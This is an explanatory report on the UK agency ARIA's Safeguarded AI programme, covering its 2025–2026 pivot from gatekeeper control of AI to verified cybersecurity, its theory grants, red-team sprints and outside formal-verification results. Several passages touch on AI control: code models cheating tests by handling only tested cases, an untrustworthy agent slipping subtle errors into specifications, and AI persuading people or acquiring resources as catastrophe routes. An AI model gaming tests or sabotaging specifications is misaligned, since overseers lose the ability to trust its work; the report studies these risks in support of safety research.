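ARIA stopped the competition for the machine-learning award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, describes how this happened. Every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, as had measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the skills he had planned to pay for. He told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

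ARIA moved the money to tooling. Ammann puts the sum at £18m, about 30% of the budget, in *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis she wrote in May 2026 after taking over the programme.

Dalrymple's reasoning is strongest for translating scientific knowledge into formal models and for searching for proofs, since developers of general models already want them to be good at mathematics and code. It is weaker for the rest of the area's task, training a controller that has a guarantee and still outperforms ordinary ones. Better general models might help engineers build such a controller, but they do not show that it can compete. ARIA cancelled the award before anyone had tried, so the cancellation neither shows that the method fails nor answers the sceptics' economic claim.

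In the interview, Dalrymple, who had earlier favoured keeping the machine-learning work secret, also said he wanted frontier companies to train their models on the open-source toolkit. A model that learns to write code by passing tests can cheat by handling only the tested cases, whereas a proof checker accepts code only if it is proved correct in every case. He expected this training to benefit the companies and to make the toolkit more useful. He did not return to his earlier worry that success would help people misuse AI.

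### The second phase of applications

Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of its work on cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. Teams in the first phase could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few.

This work was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI to customers than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explained that AI had advanced faster than it had projected, disproving its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can be used for either beneficial or harmful purposes.

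ARIA did not explain the connection, but it is easy to infer. A gatekeeper can prevent misuse only if people cannot get an equally dangerous model without one. In 2023 Dalrymple had relied on worldwide limits on computing power to stop people from bypassing his safeguards, but no such limits came into force. The argument applies less to accidents, because a grid operator who wants a reliable controller would still benefit from a certified one, however many unguarded models other people can use. ARIA's other reason, that the need for guaranteed tools was most urgent in cybersecurity, therefore better explains why it dropped its work on grids.

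Dalrymple had given two reasons of his own for turning to software. First, he had come to expect AI to change society sooner, and information technology projects get results faster than projects that involve physical equipment. Second, he wanted tools that would let people oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks by themselves. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the open internet instead of dedicated wires.

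### A change of director

Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann in spring 2026 and became Technical Advisor. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), published on 30 April, presented the handover as a normal part of its system, in which directors typically serve three years and may get two more. Dalrymple had served almost three. ARIA's programme page described the move as his own decision. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began, and ARIA promised that existing tooling contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

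It is unclear who directs the programme now. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still listed Ammann as Programme Director in mid-October 2026. By early December it listed no Programme Director, but named Dalrymple as Technical Advisor and Agustín Martínez Suñé, a researcher in formal verification and machine learning, as Science and Technology Lead. The 15 Programme Directors on ARIA's *Our team* page at that time did not include Ammann or Dalrymple. The programme page still carried the spring announcement of Ammann's appointment, and neither page explained the omission.

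### The 2026 thesis

In May 2026, Ammann wrote, without giving reasons, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. Her thesis replaces the old goal with "societal resilience", which means making software, hardware and infrastructure harder to break, whoever or whatever attacks them.

This goal has a practical advantage over the one it replaced, because resilience can grow without a treaty. A water company that installs a verified firewall is better protected even if no other company does the same, whereas in Dalrymple's game, a developer who chose the safe design while the other raced got the worst payoff. But the firewall protects people only from attacks that go through the verified system. It does not stop an AI from persuading people or gradually acquiring the means of production, both of which Dalrymple had listed among the routes to catastrophe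 in 2022.

Ammann made cybersecurity the first application because there was already evidence that the method could work. In HACMS, the DARPA programme that Dalrymple had cited in 2023, verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers. One of these components was seL4, the core of an operating system. The effort of proving software correct had grown too quickly with the software's size, but Ammann expected AI to change that. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals followed on 20 May.

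The tooling plans are more ambitious than before. Existing proof software is designed for human users, and Ammann wanted infrastructure for large numbers of AI agents. Each agent would try a line of proof on its own copy of a shared database, then merge the result with the others' work. The database could reject any new entry without a valid proof, so every theorem in it would be true as long as the checker and its axioms were sound.

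Ammann wrote that, as verification scales up, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the tooling budget therefore goes to interfaces that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The new thesis treats this reliance on specifications and assumptions, the weakness illustrated by the overflowing tank, as an unsolved research problem.

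Ammann also asked, but left open, whether frontier models would stay "reasonably steerable through 2030", a question the OAA had tried to avoid. Dalrymple's original guarantees were supposed to hold even if a network turned out to be both capable and harmful. Ammann still did not want anyone to trust AI agents blindly, but she wrote that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A proof checker cannot detect whether an untrustworthy agent has put a subtle mistake into the specification it helped to write.

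### Whether the programme narrowed

| Element | 2022 proposal | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-world model | One model, from quantum chemistry upward | Connected models of single domains | Models of particular systems, starting with software |
| Credal sets | The basis of every guarantee | Still present, in a more general mathematical form | Still an aim of the theory work |
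| Proof certificates | A condition for acting on any plan | Still central, with weaker probabilistic evidence allowed from August | Still central, with software and hardware as the first targets |
| Version control | Review of AI drafts in the manner of computer code | A shared store for models and specifications | A database for many AI agents working in parallel |
| Bargaining among stakeholders | A solver that picks the final policy | Suggestions to help people set specifications | One research topic within tooling |
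| Gatekeeper | The same rule under no special name | The central idea of the programme | No longer the goal, though some applications may include monitors and backup controllers |
| Decisive one-off use | Ending the acute risk period | Defence against rogue AIs, as an eventual application | Gone, with general resilience in its place |

The later documents keep the idea of credal sets but drop the name. Both theses call for a framework that combines Bayesian uncertainty, which people can express as probabilities, with Knightian uncertainty, which they cannot. In a 2024 appendix, Dalrymple cited Kosoy and Appel's mathematics as one way to do this. ARIA also funded a project by Kosoy, which its *Funded projects* page now marks as closed. This may only mean that the grant reached its planned end.

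ARIA describes the outcome as a "sharper focus". The safety ambition narrowed from ending the acute risk period to changing how developers deploy powerful AI, and then to protecting particular systems from attack. The first demonstrations also narrowed, from grids and supply chains to software.

In November 2025, Dalrymple said that the toolkit had been aimed narrowly at controlling cyber-physical systems, and that he now wanted it to cover software, hardware, groups of AI agents and even informal knowledge. Ammann compared the most ambitious version of the toolkit to the relational model of 1970, which most modern databases are based on. She hoped that other people would develop the most important applications after the programme finished.

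The move to software also avoids the hardest part of the original problem, which was modelling the outside world. Engineers can specify much of what a firewall should do by describing which data may pass through it. Dalrymple wrote in the 2024 thesis that such specifications, which mention only a system's inputs and outputs, cannot express any physical kind of safety. Ammann intends to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. But the programme ends in late 2027, and in May 2026 she had not decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

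## What the funded work has produced

The results can be judged against Dalrymple's own timetable, which Kolly and Segerie set out in 2023. It has four stages: early research projects, first projects in industry, a formal commitment by the leading laboratories, and an international consortium. Segerie later reviewed the post and found that the coalition-building was ahead of schedule but the technical stages were behind. ARIA had put public money into the work and Bengio had joined it, but the early research was unfinished.

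Segerie particularly wanted to see "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a small game world in which credal sets would replace ordinary probabilities. In 2023 he and Kolly knew of no infra-Bayesian simulations, and they wanted someone to fill this gap before going much deeper into the plan. As of early December 2026 no public prototype of the game seems to exist, and neither the 2026 thesis nor ARIA's list of theory projects mentions one. A toy game needs no treaty or model of the biosphere, so if nobody has built one, either nobody made it a priority or it is harder than it looks.

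### Theory

ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, most at British universities. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. Together the teams are supposed to produce a single "dissertation-length definition" of the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates.

The languages have to support very different kinds of model. In 2023 Dalrymple was trying to bring seven kinds into a single formalism, including differential equations with random terms, Markov chains (systems that jump between states at random) and probabilistic logic programs. Without a shared formalism, the connected domain models in the 2024 thesis cannot exchange results in a form that a checker can use.

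The definition does not appear to be public. ARIA listed it among the programme's planned deliverables in the May 2026 thesis, and in September its projects page still called it the "intended output". By then at least seven of the 22 projects had closed, including one on the "core representation" for Safeguarded AI, though their grants may simply have ended as planned. So far, outsiders can read only a number of separate papers.

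*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), supported by ARIA grants, shows how to combine certificates of stability. It deals with composing models, which Dalrymple had called the hard part.

A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number, rather like a measure of stored energy. The number is zero at a chosen resting point and positive everywhere else. If the system also receives inputs from outside, the function has to satisfy

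d*φ*/d*t* ≤ *α*(*a*) − *κ*(*φ*)

where *φ* is the number, *a* is the current input, *α*(*a*) measures how hard that input disturbs the system, and *κ* is a function that starts at zero and grows with *φ*. When the disturbance stops, *φ* falls towards zero and the system settles. When a small disturbance continues, *φ* can rise only until the two terms on the right balance. Engineers call this input-to-state stability. They can check the inequality directly from the system's equations without solving them, which is useful because many such equations have no exact solution that anyone can write down.

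Assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985, starts from the fact that a component rarely behaves well in every possible environment. Engineers therefore prove that if a component's inputs meet a stated assumption, its outputs will meet a stated guarantee. To connect several components, they check two conditions. The parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply each part's assumption. The parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee for the whole system. If both conditions hold, the engineers have certified the whole system without searching its combined states.

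This also covers parts that may affect each other, but somebody has to find assumptions and guarantees that fit together. In the easy case of 20 independent variables, a checker could examine each one alone.

In an invented example, a pump shakes a tank. Each has a Lyapunov function, *E*₁ for the pump and *E*₂ for the tank, and each number, left alone, falls at an hourly rate equal to its own value. The shaking pushes *E*₂ up at a rate of at most 0.4*E*₁. The total *E*₁ + *E*₂ therefore changes at a rate of at most

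−*E*₁ − *E*₂ + 0.4*E*₁ = −0.6*E*₁ − *E*₂

This is negative unless both are at rest, so the total is a Lyapunov function for the pair. Capucci and Myers call the allowance that the coupling takes up "slack", which is 0.4 here. Slacks add up as more parts join, and the combined certificate fails if they consume all of the natural decline. With a push of 1.3*E*₁, the total can rise, so it does not show that the pair is stable. The pair is still stable because 2*E*₁ + *E*₂ always falls, but to find that function someone has to think of counting the pump twice.

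Capucci and Myers prove the general rule for a broad class of systems that includes simple state machines, and build a separate version for Lyapunov functions. They also prove that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to the detailed system if the simplification faithfully follows the system's behaviour. Dalrymple's plan needs something like this because its policies work at several levels of abstraction. Myers and Sophie Libkind had announced assume-guarantee reasoning as a goal a year earlier in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025).

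The paper covers the algebra of certificates and leaves practical implementations to later work. Its Lyapunov result is for systems whose equations are known exactly, so it doesn't address the possibility that the equations are wrong. The authors hope to extend the result to supermartingales, the certificates for random systems that Dalrymple had mentioned in 2023.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) had already widened what those certificates can cover. Abate and Giacobbe each lead one of ARIA's theory projects. A reach-avoid certificate is for a system that must reach a goal safely, but many real requirements never end. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to its charger. The method shows that the robot is certain to keep returning as long as it stays inside some region of states, and it puts an upper limit on the robot's chance of ever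 leaving that region. If that limit is 3%, the robot meets the requirement with a probability of at least 97%.

The team also built a prototype that searches for a control policy and its certificate at the same time. It calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability for several examples with infinitely many states, which existing tools could not handle. This is the closest the published theory comes to the missing toy, because a computer finds a policy and proves something about it. But the prototype uses ordinary probabilities instead of credal sets, and searches only for policies and certificates that are polynomials of a known degree.

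Theorems and small prototypes can establish that a method is sound, but not whether anyone can find the right assumptions and functions for an electricity grid. The programme had left that question to the platform and application teams.

### The platform and the first applications

The platform consists of the software that stores and checks proofs and the interfaces people would use to work with it. ARIA expected to spend £14.2m on three to six teams for this work and to decide after 12 months whether to continue, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call. In May 2026 the thesis still described the infrastructure by listing desired features. ARIA reports that teams are building and testing the toolkit, but its programme page does not announce a public release. Until the toolkit is publicly released, outsiders cannot check the programme's claim that experts without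 mathematical training will be able to use it.

Nine teams took part in the first phase of applications. Two of them were at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's most detailed public account is of SAILS, a pharmaceutical supply-chain team led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

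The team can learn from the interviews which failures people in the business fear and might pay to avoid. The models show that at least part of a supply chain can be described formally. Neither provides a guarantee, which would require a controller or planning tool with a checked certificate, and a record of how it performed when real shipments were late or demand jumped. ARIA has not reported either from any of the nine teams. The first phase was only meant to prepare for the second, which ARIA cancelled before it could produce the working demonstrations.

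### The cybersecurity projects

The largest new commitment is £22m for eight cybersecurity projects, more than a third of the programme's budget. ARIA originally offered £20m for three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and one "red team", which attacks it. It has published only a general description of the projects' goals, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

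ARIA's call for proposals gives examples of what such a team might do. One is a control plane for WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections between computers. The control plane decides which devices may find and reach which others. The team would prove that only authenticated and authorised devices ever get that access, even after somebody changes the policy or revokes a device. Another example is a verified front end for SSH, the protocol through which administrators log in to most of the world's servers. This front end would have to handle any bytes that an attacker unknown to the server might send.

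Work proceeds in eight-week sprints. The blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and chooses its next target. The red team is allowed to watch the whole development process, so it can learn the design before it attacks. ARIA expected most blue teams to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. It scores them partly on whether anyone is likely to adopt what they build.

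If the red team breaks in even though the proof is valid, the fault must be in the specification, the assumptions, or some part of the system that the proof left out. A checker cannot find these errors. A week without a successful attack is weaker evidence, because real attackers can take longer.

According to the call, the first sprint was to begin on 1 September 2026, so the first attack reports would have been due in October. ARIA's programme page lists no results yet. The first milestone comes after three sprints, in early 2027 at the earliest, and the projects end in November 2027. ARIA is still accepting proposals for more blue teams.

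### Evidence from outside the programme

Most of the evidence that this approach could succeed comes from work that ARIA did not fund. DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, produced verified components that withstood sustained attack. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, co-wrote an account of it. The programme is good evidence that proofs can protect a real machine against skilled attackers, but people wrote those proofs slowly and at great expense.

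The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. The true figure would probably be higher, because the effort has tended to grow faster than the code.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this labour AI could take over. They gave ordinary language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where an automatic solver does much of the proving, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the author usually has to write more of the proof.

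These figures are more than a year old, and the tasks were easier than ARIA's because the models received a ready-made specification and wrote each program from scratch. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classifies this kind of test separately from Dalek Bench, in which a model has to complete or repair proofs inside an existing codebase.

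More recent work has moved to software that people already use. Nora Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the organisation that develops Lean had a general-purpose AI translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into Lean. The AI also proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always gives back the original. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

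The proofs concerned the compiled code, the form in which a computer runs a program. This matters because a compiler can introduce a flaw even when the source code is correct, and because ARIA wants its own teams to extend their proofs to this level and eventually to the hardware. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 1.5 million per library. No one will read them, but that isn't necessary if the proof checker is sound.

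On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version from 25 November. These results make it hard to maintain that finding proofs will remain the main obstacle for ordinary software.

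All this supports ARIA's technical bet but makes it harder to say what ARIA's money adds. Anthropic verified its 123 libraries without the programme's toolkit, within two months of the planned start of the first sprint. ARIA's teams can still contribute by choosing components that protect critical systems, having an independent red team test those components, and getting operators to install them.

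### Why the specification becomes the weak point

The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century. Once a checker accepts a proof of such a conjecture, they only have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the familiar one. Hardly any software has a specification that is so short and whose meaning is so well agreed.

A standard classroom example is a program that sorts a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The zlib theorem about recovering the original file covers files that the compressor produced. It does not by itself establish what happens when an attacker sends a damaged file that no compressor would produce.

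Even when the specification is right, false assumptions can cause failures. ARIA's WireGuard example assumes that the encrypted tunnels work and that identities are issued correctly. If a careless administrator issues an identity to an attacker, the control plane will let the attacker in without violating the theorem. At the hardware level, processor instructions are usually defined only in prose manuals hundreds of pages long, and two manufacturers may interpret the same passage differently.

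Faster proof search does not correct such mistakes and may make them easier to miss. A person who spends months on a proof has many chances to notice that the theorem is the wrong one, whereas an AI that finishes overnight may simply deliver it. ARIA also warns that relentless automated search will find any flaw in a proof checker that lets a false proof through, so it invited teams to verify the checkers themselves.

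There are also attacks that no specification of the software would cover. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from what it calls "pure cyber", in which an attacker exploits the behaviour of code by sending it data. The rest involves methods such as tricking an employee or tampering with a supplier. Proofs can help against pure cyber attacks, and ARIA requires every team to publish its specifications and proofs so that outsiders can look for omissions.
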